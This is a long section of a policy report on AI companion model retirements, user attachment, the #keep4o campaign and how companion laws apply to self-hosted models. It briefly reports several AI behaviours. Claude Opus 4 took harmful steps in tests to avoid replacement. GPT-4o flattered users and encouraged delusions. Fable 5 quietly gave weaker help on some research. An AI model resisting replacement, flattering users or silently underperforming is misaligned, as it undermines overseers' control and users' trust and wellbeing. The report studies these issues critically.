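| Paid access to old models | The old model, until the provider ends the offer | Grows with each model it keeps | The flaws remain, but the provider can still monitor and reroute |
| Dated versions | The same weights, for a limited period | Similar to paid access | Similar to paid access |
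| Personality settings | A similar tone | Low | Low, unless a setting brings back flattery |
| Exportable memories | The shared history | Low, but leaving becomes easier | Users can take the history to a service with fewer safeguards |
| Explained changes | Nothing, but they know what happened | Low | Too much detail helps people evade the rules |
| Released weights | The old model, permanently | Little to run, but rivals get the model too | The provider can no longer correct or monitor it |

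### Longer notice

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice before retiring the model, and they had expected more. According to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), Altman pledged "plenty of advance notice" after the backlash of August 2025, and said in a livestream on October 29 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". OpenAI announced the retirement exactly three months later. The livestream statement was not a promise to keep the model, but many users took it as one, and the campaign now calls the episode a deception.

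Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, developers get at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. The minimum was longer in autumn 2024, when Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months, subject to a footnote. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice in 2025, but every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic also lists an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, about a year after its release, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2.

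These dates apply to developers. In the Claude app, where people are more likely to have a companion, models disappear much sooner:

| Model | Left the Claude app | Left the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | January 16, 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 16, 2026 | August 5, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | May 26, 2026 | November 30, 2026 |

The January dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the May date comes from *Anthropic to Remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 From Claude.ai Chat* (Shelar, 2026), which reports that users were sharing screenshots of the removal notice four days before that date. Users who knew about the developer interface could have kept using Sonnet 4.5 there for another six months.

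The experimental evidence for giving notice comes from Kim and colleagues (a different study from Kim's work on GitHub). As Do and colleagues summarise it, people who were warned before an immersive interaction with an AI ended felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly, and the warning made the most difference to the more strongly attached. But ending an interaction in an experiment is a much smaller loss than ending a relationship of a year or more, and feeling less loss doesn't necessarily make someone stay with the provider.

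Soulmate's closure suggests that advance notice doesn't always prevent distress. Users had about a week to say goodbye, but they still expressed "deep grief", according to Banks, a researcher who began studying them that week and spoke to Scientific American. The study had no comparison group, so users might have felt even worse without the warning.

Strictly promising notice before removing a model could also do harm. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days. If it had promised users 60 days' notice before removing any version of GPT-4o, it would have had to keep that update running until the summer.

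### Keeping the old model running

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in preserving old models, but it has promised less than some campaigners believe. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back, but the commitment does not give anyone access in the meantime. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement. Its reasons include safety as well as users' attachment to models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful steps to avoid being replaced when it had no other option, and the company hopes that gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely.

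Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to all paying users of the Claude app and to developers who apply, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not committed to doing the same for other models. Eleven days after retiring Opus 3, it removed the much newer Opus 4 and 4.1 from the app.

Users asked for the same treatment for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't get it. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* describes people who compared its removal to a personal loss. The petition *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status* says the issue is "functional collaboration", not emotional dependency, and asks Anthropic not to repeat OpenAI's mistake. The #Keep4o Community (2026) credits Anthropic with delaying Sonnet 4.5's retirement because of user demand, but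 Anthropic's release notes and retirement schedule show no delay.

Anthropic's explanation for retiring models is that the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number. A provider has to keep hardware ready for each model even when few people are using it, so the price that would cover an old model's costs is roughly

price per user = *F* / *N* + *c*

where *F* is the monthly cost of keeping the model ready, *N* is the number of people paying for it, and *c* is the cost of answering one person's messages. Suppose *F* is $1 million. With 100,000 subscribers, each would have to pay $10 a month on top of *c*. With 5,000, each would have to pay $200. As people drift away, the price for the rest goes up, which drives more of them away. But if GPT-4o really had 800,000 daily users, each one's share would have been only $1.25, so cost is a weaker argument for retiring GPT-4o than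 for retiring a model with a few thousand admirers.

In May 2026, the campaigners proposed a "Legacy Tier" along these lines. OpenAI would run a frozen GPT-4o for an extra fee, with daily limits such as 50,000 tokens on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. These limits may be too low for the people who want the model most. If each message includes 10,000 tokens of earlier conversation, as in the example of the companion user, the premium plan would allow 20 messages a day and the basic plan five. The campaigners also count training as free because the model would never change, but they leave out safety work. OpenAI would still have to monitor the old model's conversations and deal with any harm it did.

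Some companies let customers keep a model for the length of their contract. When GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Claude Sonnet 4.6 from its coding assistant, Copilot, in August, it exempted customers with annual subscriptions. This gives users a known end date and limits the provider's costs. A companion app could similarly guarantee a model for each year that a customer pays for in advance.

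Dated versions work similarly, and they expire too. GPT-5, whose arrival set off the protests of August 2025, was due to shut down by December 11, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026). Settings can also disappear. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's developer interface no longer accepts a temperature setting, and earlier versions reject any unusual value for newer models. A developer who used that setting to make a companion more playful on Sonnet 4.5 can't carry it over to the replacement Anthropic recommends.

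A provider may be unable to keep even a sincere promise of access. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), Anthropic had to disable the model for every customer to comply. It restored access on July 1. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model would have kept working.

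### Settings, memories and explanations

OpenAI's main substitute for GPT-4o was a set of personality controls. Users can choose a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said in January 2026 that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that these improvements allowed it to retire GPT-4o. It also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preachy answers, which addresses complaints about rules as well as personality.

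The campaigners found GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcement did not include how many former GPT-4o users thought the controls were good enough, so it is hard to say which view was more common. The controls also only adjust whichever model is underneath. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that it left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. Users who tuned it to sound like their old companion had about four months before the model changed again.

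Anthropic gives users advice on doing this themselves. It published a guide after a trial retirement interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced a request for more support for people who valued a particular model. *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends trying newer models as soon as a retirement is announced, using the kinds of conversation that matter most to the user. It also suggests turning on memory, and asking Claude to read some favourite conversations and write instructions for itself from them. The company admits that these methods "can only go so far" and warns that most of its models have lasted about a year. That warning may be the most useful part for someone deciding whether to build a companion on Claude.

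Memory that carries over to new models can help a provider keep its users. Since August 2026, users of the Claude app have been able to see, edit and delete each thing Claude remembers about them, and a new model can draw on the same store. Users can leave more easily if they can export their conversations, as Inflection allowed users of its chatbot Pi to do when it shifted its business toward companies. A provider that still wants its customers has less reason to offer exports, though people might be more willing to start a companion on a service they know they can leave.

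Explaining a change doesn't preserve a personality, but it can save users from guessing. ChatGPT's safety routing caused suspicion partly because people discovered it before OpenAI confirmed it. Anthropic made a similar mistake with Fable 5. It disclosed in the technical documentation that the model would, without telling users, give less effective help with some research on building advanced AI. After an outcry in June 2026, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026) welcomed this but wanted the restriction removed. An explanation can satisfy people who object to secrecy, but not those who object to the rule itself.

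### When users want to keep a harmful trait

The hardest case for a provider is a model whose most popular trait is also its most dangerous. GPT-4o's admirers valued its warmth, but some of that warmth looked like flattery to OpenAI. Anthropic treats sycophancy as a matter of user wellbeing, as it does conversations about suicide.

This may be why Opus 3 was easy for Anthropic to keep. The company described it as its best-aligned model at the time of its release and praised its honesty and emotional sensitivity. Users loved it for traits that Anthropic also approved of. By contrast, the campaign's press release quotes Roon, the OpenAI developer mentioned earlier, as calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping that it would die soon.

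The campaigners argue that adults who pay for a service should be able to choose the model they talk to, and that many disabled people depended on GPT-4o. They call it a "cognitive bridge" that helped neurodivergent users deal with other people. Campaign members surveyed 604 users, and 75% said their human connections had improved. The campaigners also asked for a "Safety Waiver", under which OpenAI would let them keep GPT-4o despite the company's concerns.

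Some of the evidence they offer is weak. People who answer a campaign's survey are likely to be those the model helped. The press release also cites Lai's study as proof that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to join the protest, though Lai studied only people who had already joined. But the argument for choice doesn't depend on these numbers. People are free to take many risks with their own wellbeing, and a model that harms a small minority may do a lot of good for everyone else.

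OpenAI's case for withdrawing GPT-4o rests on that minority. According to Eastern Eye, the company described incidents linked to the model as "incredibly heartbreaking situations" and said it had kept the model available to paying users only while it made improvements. The clinicians' poor ratings of GPT-4o's replies in a crisis support that case. Etienne Brisson, founder of The Human Line Project, expected some people to grieve for the model but hoped its removal would reduce harm.

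The two sides disagree most about whether users can judge the risk. A waiver makes sense for someone who discounts what GPT-4o says because they know it flatters them, but much less for someone whose delusion the model is encouraging, because that person will probably think only the model is telling the truth. A provider can't easily tell these two people apart when they sign.

OpenAI has also been inconsistent. In its January announcement, it attributed the retirement to better replacements, low use and a wish to focus on newer models, and didn't mention harm. It also kept selling dated versions of GPT-4o to developers, who could build companion apps on them. Those versions predate the update that caused the flattery scandal, which is a partial defence. But if GPT-4o was too risky for paying adults on ChatGPT, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable for them to use it through a developer's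 app.

If a developer can separate warmth from agreement, a new model could keep the affectionate tone while telling users when they are wrong, and most of the conflict would disappear. OpenAI's personality controls are a bet that this is possible. Some users would still be disappointed, because the agreement was part of what felt warm to them.

### Should OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights?

In February 2026, the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI publish the weights of text-only versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 if it no longer wanted to run the models. The campaigners called the models "a public utility, not just a private asset". They also demanded continued access in ChatGPT, which would have left OpenAI in control.

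Releasing GPT-4o's weights is the only measure in the table that would give permanence to people like Rui's user. OpenAI updated the model several times, so it would have to pick a version or publish them all. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, but the model may well be too large to run on a home computer. In that case, most people would use it through a hosting company, which could monitor conversations and add crisis help if it chose to.

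Embodied, which made a companion robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, set a small-scale precedent. When it closed after a funding round collapsed, it introduced OpenMoxie, a community project meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. Embodied had no business left to protect, whereas OpenAI would be giving its rivals a popular product to copy and improve.

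The release would add little to the danger from criminals, because open-weight models had roughly matched GPT-4o's abilities by the end of 2024. The risk lies in the personality. If all of GPT-4o's estimated 800,000 daily users moved to the released model, and they showed signs of suicidal planning or intent as often as other ChatGPT users, about 1,200 of them would show such signs in a given week. The invented rates used earlier were 40 undesired replies per 100 from GPT-4o and 19 per 100 from the updated GPT-5. At those rates, if each of these people had one difficult conversation, the release would add about 250 undesired replies a week. Fewer people would probably move, but those who did may be at higher risk than this estimate assumes.

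By comparison, the earlier estimate was that one to 47 people in such a crisis had moved to other local models. Releasing the model these users want could therefore move far more people beyond OpenAI's safeguards than retiring it did.

OpenAI could publish a corrected version later, but people who wanted a companion that never changes would be the least likely to install it. No form of release can guarantee users an unchanging model and also let OpenAI correct it. OpenAI could instead license GPT-4o to a few hosts that agree to add crisis routing and accept corrections. That would protect users if OpenAI lost interest in the model, but it would bring back the kind of interruption that drove many away.

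On balance, the case for releasing these weights is weak as long as OpenAI believes the model handles crises badly. The case is stronger for a model like Opus 3, whose character Anthropic approves of, though Anthropic has promised only to preserve its weights.

### Do these measures stop people from leaving?

The best evidence on practical help comes from Do and colleagues, who counted exports, temporary access, refunds, farewell conversations and mental health resources, among other things, as help. Forums whose users got none of these had a larger jump in loneliness, a slightly larger rise in depressive language and more negative expressions of grief. The gap in loneliness then shrank by about 3.8% a day. At that rate it would have closed after about ten days, which suggests that help mainly softens the first shock. Only eight of the 30 changes came with any help, too few to tell which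 kind works. Companies that offer help may also handle other things better, which could explain some of the difference.

The researchers measured the language of people who were still posting. They didn't count cancellations, so someone who left quietly for an open-weight model would disappear from their data.

OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o is the closest thing to a test of whether paid access to an old model keeps users, and the result is unclear. The campaigners believe that Altman's reassurances in October 2025 prevented a mass cancellation, but they have no figures. The users who left in Duchesne and Xu's survey did so despite having access to the old model, and most of them blamed routing. The campaign also called for a "Global Cancellation Strike" on the day GPT-4o was finally retired. Only OpenAI's subscription records could show how many people took part and how many came back.

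Some ways of softening a change aim to help people leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending for its companions, and they prototyped some. One companion looks like a cloud and has a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start. Others clearly mark role-play as fiction or help the user practise skills for relationships with people. The researchers offer these designs as a starting point for discussion and have not shown that they reduce grief. A provider that used them would be trying to send users back to other people, and would count some departures as a success.

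Advance notice can also unintentionally help users leave. Many of the Soulmate users in Banks's study tried to rebuild their companion on another platform, and the week's warning gave them time to prepare. A longer, kinder retirement gives users more time to adjust to the new model, but also more time to export everything and move elsewhere.

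## Which laws apply, and do they reach self-hosted models?

The main laws on AI companions and general-purpose AI models don't clearly impose duties on someone who runs a companion at home for their own use. They bind people and companies that offer a companion to others, put a large model on the market, or supply a digital service to consumers. In California, the maker of a chat program that runs on a home computer might still have duties, and so might a hobbyist who lets friends use a companion.

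| Law | In force since | Who has to comply | Does it bind someone who runs a model only for themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone who makes a companion platform available to a user in the state | Probably not |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Anyone who operates a companion for a user or provides one | No |
| China's measures on human-like interactive services | July 2026 | Services offered to the public, and app stores | Almost certainly not |
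| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Companies that put such models on the market | No |
| EU Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | January 2022 | Businesses that supply digital services to consumers | No |

### What companion services have to do

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The operator must have and publish a procedure to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service if they mention either. It must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they could reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

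Most of these duties began on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish data from the reports. The figures won't include people who talk to local models, so if distressed users moved to them, the number of referrals would fall, which could look like an improvement.

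It isn't always clear which chatbots the law covers. ChatGPT, for example, can keep up a relationship with a user, but most people use it for other things. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says that coverage may depend on subjective judgements, such as whether repeated conversations are "sustained", and that uncertainty is likely to be greatest for general-purpose products.

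New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Mondaq. It defines a companion more narrowly than California's law does. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, the system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters, so a companion that only responds to the user might not be covered. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. Under *N.Y. General Business § 1702*, operators must also tell every user, adult or child, that they aren't talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours.

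These reminders may not achieve much. Eom and colleagues argue that warnings are designed for people who will stop once they know the risks, but the people they interviewed already knew and carried on.

China's rules go much further. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives, or cater to any user so much that they become emotionally dependent. A model as flattering as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might well break that last rule. Fines run from about $1,500 to $30,000, which is little for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering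 the service.

Users in China also gained some protection against losing a companion. Providers must let them copy their chat history and must give notice before closing a service, if they can. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of the measures, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), gave users a right to delete their chat history but not to copy it, though its notice rule also covered the withdrawal of features. The final rule covers only the end of a service, so it doesn't require a warning before a provider changes a companion's personality. Another article could encourage such changes, because it requires providers that train models to regularly update their training data and keep improving the service, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

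The draft measures defined a provider as an organisation or individual that provides such a service, but the final measures don't define the term. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) points out that neither version settles whether a company that supplies the underlying model for someone else's app is a provider. The rules on training data suggest that it might be. But the measures apply only to services for the public in China, and a person who runs a companion for their own use isn't offering a service to the public.

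### Who is the operator of a companion at home?

Suppose Ana, the invented user, lives in California. She downloaded an open-weight model from a website, runs it on her own computer with a free chat program, and has given it a character and a memory. SB 243 can apply only if her setup is a companion chatbot and it has an operator, meaning someone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state".

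Her companion fits the definition of a companion chatbot because it holds human-like conversations, remembers her and keeps up a relationship. The law has no exception for software that runs on the user's own machine, but it is harder to identify anyone who counts as the operator.

Ana herself fits the definition of an operator poorly, because a court would probably read "a user" as somebody other than the operator. If she counted as making the platform available to herself, she would have to publish a suicide-prevention procedure, report her own crisis referrals to the state and, if she were hurt because the procedure was missing, bring any claim against herself. New York's law avoids this problem by excluding operators from its definition of a user. If Ana operates the companion, it therefore has no legal user for the duties to protect.

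The model's developer made the weights available to everyone, including Ana. But a weights file has no chat window, character or memory, so it is hard to call either the file or the website that stores it a platform for talking to companions.

The maker of the chat program is a better candidate for the operator. Under SB 243, a companion platform is one that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", and a program designed for role-play does this. The law doesn't require the operator to charge money. A general-purpose program such as Ollama is a weaker candidate than one with built-in characters and memory. The developer could build in a message that refers users to a crisis line, but the other duties would be hard to meet. The developer couldn't count the referrals unless the program reported them, which would worry people who chose local software for its privacy. If the code is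 open, the developer also couldn't stop users from deleting the message.

So Ana's companion probably has no operator, unless a volunteer programmer has become one without realising it. That changes if she gives a friend in California an account on her computer, because she is then making the companion available to a user, and the law has no minimum number of users and no exception for hobbyists. A company that sells a companion app is also an operator, even if it runs an open-weight model made by someone else. Bass, Berry & Sims points out that the duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available, whether or not they developed it.

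### What the EU requires of model makers

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that make models, so it could in principle protect people wherever they run one. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", in which case its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

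Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary. According to PPC Land, the exemption depends on a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. A developer can lose it by charging for commercial use, or by requiring personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. The Act's duties can therefore be heaviest for developers of the strongest open-weight models, and tend to be lightest for developers of models small enough to run on a home computer.

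None of these duties specifically requires crisis referrals or break reminders. The Act's duties on organisations that use AI also do not apply to people who use it for purely personal purposes.

People who fine-tune a companion are very unlikely to become model providers themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a substitute for cases where the original figure is unavailable. The threshold is then a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

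operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The user who rebuilt Luca trained a model with 31 billion parameters on 16,050 conversations. If each conversation contained 1,000 tokens and the model was trained on the full set three times, the training took about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/3,700 of the lower threshold.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so someone who does this and shares the result would normally have none of a provider's duties. A company that used a lot of computing to retrain a model to be safer might take on those duties.

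### Can a changed personality end a contract?

Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive lets a business change a service that a consumer already uses beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, but only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The change must not cost the consumer anything extra, and the business must explain it clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the business must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer does not have this right to leave if they can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

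To decide whether a new personality counts as more than a minor harm, the directive's introduction calls for an objective test based on the service's purpose and what is normal for services of its type. Replika's users might have had a strong case when the company removed erotic role-play, because an intimate relationship was much of what they used the app for. Someone with a companion on ChatGPT would probably have a weaker case, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, and a colder assistant can still do nearly everything it did before. A subscriber might have a stronger case over the loss of GPT-4o itself, especially if their plan's description had mentioned it.

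OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 illustrates how the exception could work. Existing subscribers got GPT-4o back without paying more, so they would then have had little reason to end their contracts over its removal. Free users would have had to start paying to get it back. The directive can cover free services when consumers provide personal data, but ending a free contract gives users little more than closing the app does.

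A monthly subscriber also gains little, because they can usually cancel anyway. The right is worth more to people who pay in advance. Someone who paid €240 for a year and left after five months would get €140 back. They could also ask for the content they created, though it is unclear whether that includes the companion's messages.

Article 19 protects consumers from unwanted changes mainly by making it cheaper to leave. It doesn't entitle anyone to the old personality, so it could slightly increase the number who move elsewhere.

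### Does legal pressure push users beyond the law's reach?

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety while its products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states filed separate suits but share lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted industry-wide policies (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

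Some of the claims concern traits that people with AI companions value. The states describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of manipulating users and making them dependent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Arizona accuses OpenAI of, among other things, hiding its use of such design and offering an addictive product without adequate age checks. The states want penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt testing of advanced AI until OpenAI meets certain conditions. Courts have not yet ruled on the allegations, but if the states win or OpenAI settles, making ChatGPT less warm and checking more users' ages would be obvious ways to comply.

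A company that only publishes weights is harder to sue on these grounds, because many of the claims depend on what OpenAI told its customers. Arkansas has added claims of negligence and defective design. These depend less on advertising, so they might extend more easily to the developer of a downloadable model.

The suits could therefore contribute to a feedback loop. Legal pressure leads closed services to tighten their rules, some users leave for models that the law doesn't reach, and harm on those models leads to more legal pressure, again mostly on the closed services. The evidence for the first step is good, since safety or regulation was behind half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues catalogued. The second step has some support. Most of the former ChatGPT users in Duchesne and Xu's survey left because of routing, but very few of the departing users that researchers have traced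 went to local models. Nothing yet suggests that harm on local models has led to tighter rules for closed ones, so for now legal pressure is at most pushing some users toward local models.

Age checks on pornography sites are a useful comparison, because they also restrict the services that obey the law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) examined Google searches in American states that had passed such laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by almost half, and those for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by about a quarter. Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, but the pattern suggests that many people will switch to a less regulated service when it is easy to reach. Self-hosting takes far more effort, so small companion sites with weak age checks are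 a closer match to the sites that didn't comply, and they may gain more users from new rules than local models do.

The high estimate is that 31,000 of GPT-4o's last 800,000 daily users, fewer than 4%, moved to local models. A rule that made closed services safer could therefore still help most of the people it was meant for. It would be least effective for those with the strongest reasons to avoid it, such as teenagers looking for a romantic companion.

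Attachment could also weaken regulation earlier, by making companies reluctant to change a popular model. In 150 posts written in Japanese and English on August 8 and 9, 2025, just after GPT-4o's first removal, users often described the model as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. The Japanese posts were mostly about loss and expressed significantly more attachment, while the English ones contained more anger, commentary and memes. Such reactions could leave a company very little time to correct a model's behaviour, even for safety reasons, and people might resist changes to robots they live with even more strongly. This is a reason to change models gradually, keep the old and new versions available side by side, and measure attachment before it becomes a problem.

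OpenAI's quick promise to restore GPT-4o fits this argument. But the posts cover only two days, and indifferent people had little reason to post. The posts also express anger at a company's decision, which may not reliably predict how the same people would react to a law. The 20 companion users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed rejected both prohibition and deregulation. They felt that companies avoided responsibility while controlling whether a relationship could continue.

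### What lawmakers could do about open-weight companions

Duties on hosts and app stores would probably cover the most people, including customers who don't know their app runs an open-weight model. A host can add crisis referrals, and an app store can refuse to list a companion app that lacks them. China already requires app stores to check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments. Dong and Wang propose dividing duties by what each company knows. A company that supplies a general model would have only basic duties unless it knew, or should have known, that an app was using the model for emotional companionship. In that case, it would have to take reasonable precautions, such as warning the app's developer or cutting off access.

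The main objection is that a host may have to examine intimate messages to find out who needs help. AI governance specialist Xin Yanyan, interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), says that balancing protection against users' autonomy will remain a practical problem for China's new rules. Strict hosts would give people another reason to self-host, and an app store cannot control files that users download from a website.

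Rules on releasing models could help even people like Ana. A government could require developers to test and improve how a model responds to someone in crisis before they publish its weights. Further training can weaken these safeguards, and developers might publish from a country with looser rules. Still, good crisis responses may survive further training better than refusals to write erotic scenes, because few users have a reason to remove them. Someone like Luca's user could still weaken them by accident.

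Continuity rights would instead give people fewer reasons to leave closed services. According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, written submissions to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance mention the #Keep4o movement. The post describes a complaint that abrupt, poorly explained model retirements affect users' trust and access, as well as the welfare of AI systems. It also says Exybris argued in a submission that AI policy favours people with institutional backing and technical credentials over those who lose a model. The writer wanted to persuade Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone replied suggesting the official feedback form.

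Such rights could range from a minimum notice period to guaranteed access to an old model. Notice and exportable conversations cost little to provide, and China's measures already require both when a service closes. Guaranteed access would do much more for people attached to a particular personality, but keeping an old model running has costs and risks. Lawmakers would need an exception for urgent safety problems, and providers might be tempted to use it for changes they wanted to make anyway.

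Governments and charities could also make self-hosting safer by paying for an optional crisis filter that runs on the user's own computer, so that no company sees the messages. They could publish advice on encrypting chat files and on recognising when a companion has started to encourage a delusion. Lee, Howison and colleagues recommend that developers make new models work with the community's software from the day of release, so that volunteers can spend more time on improvements instead of repairs. Developers could supply the filter in the same way. However, the people who most need the filter might switch it off. Software that makes self-hosting safer may also make it easier, so more people might leave services that offer stronger protection.
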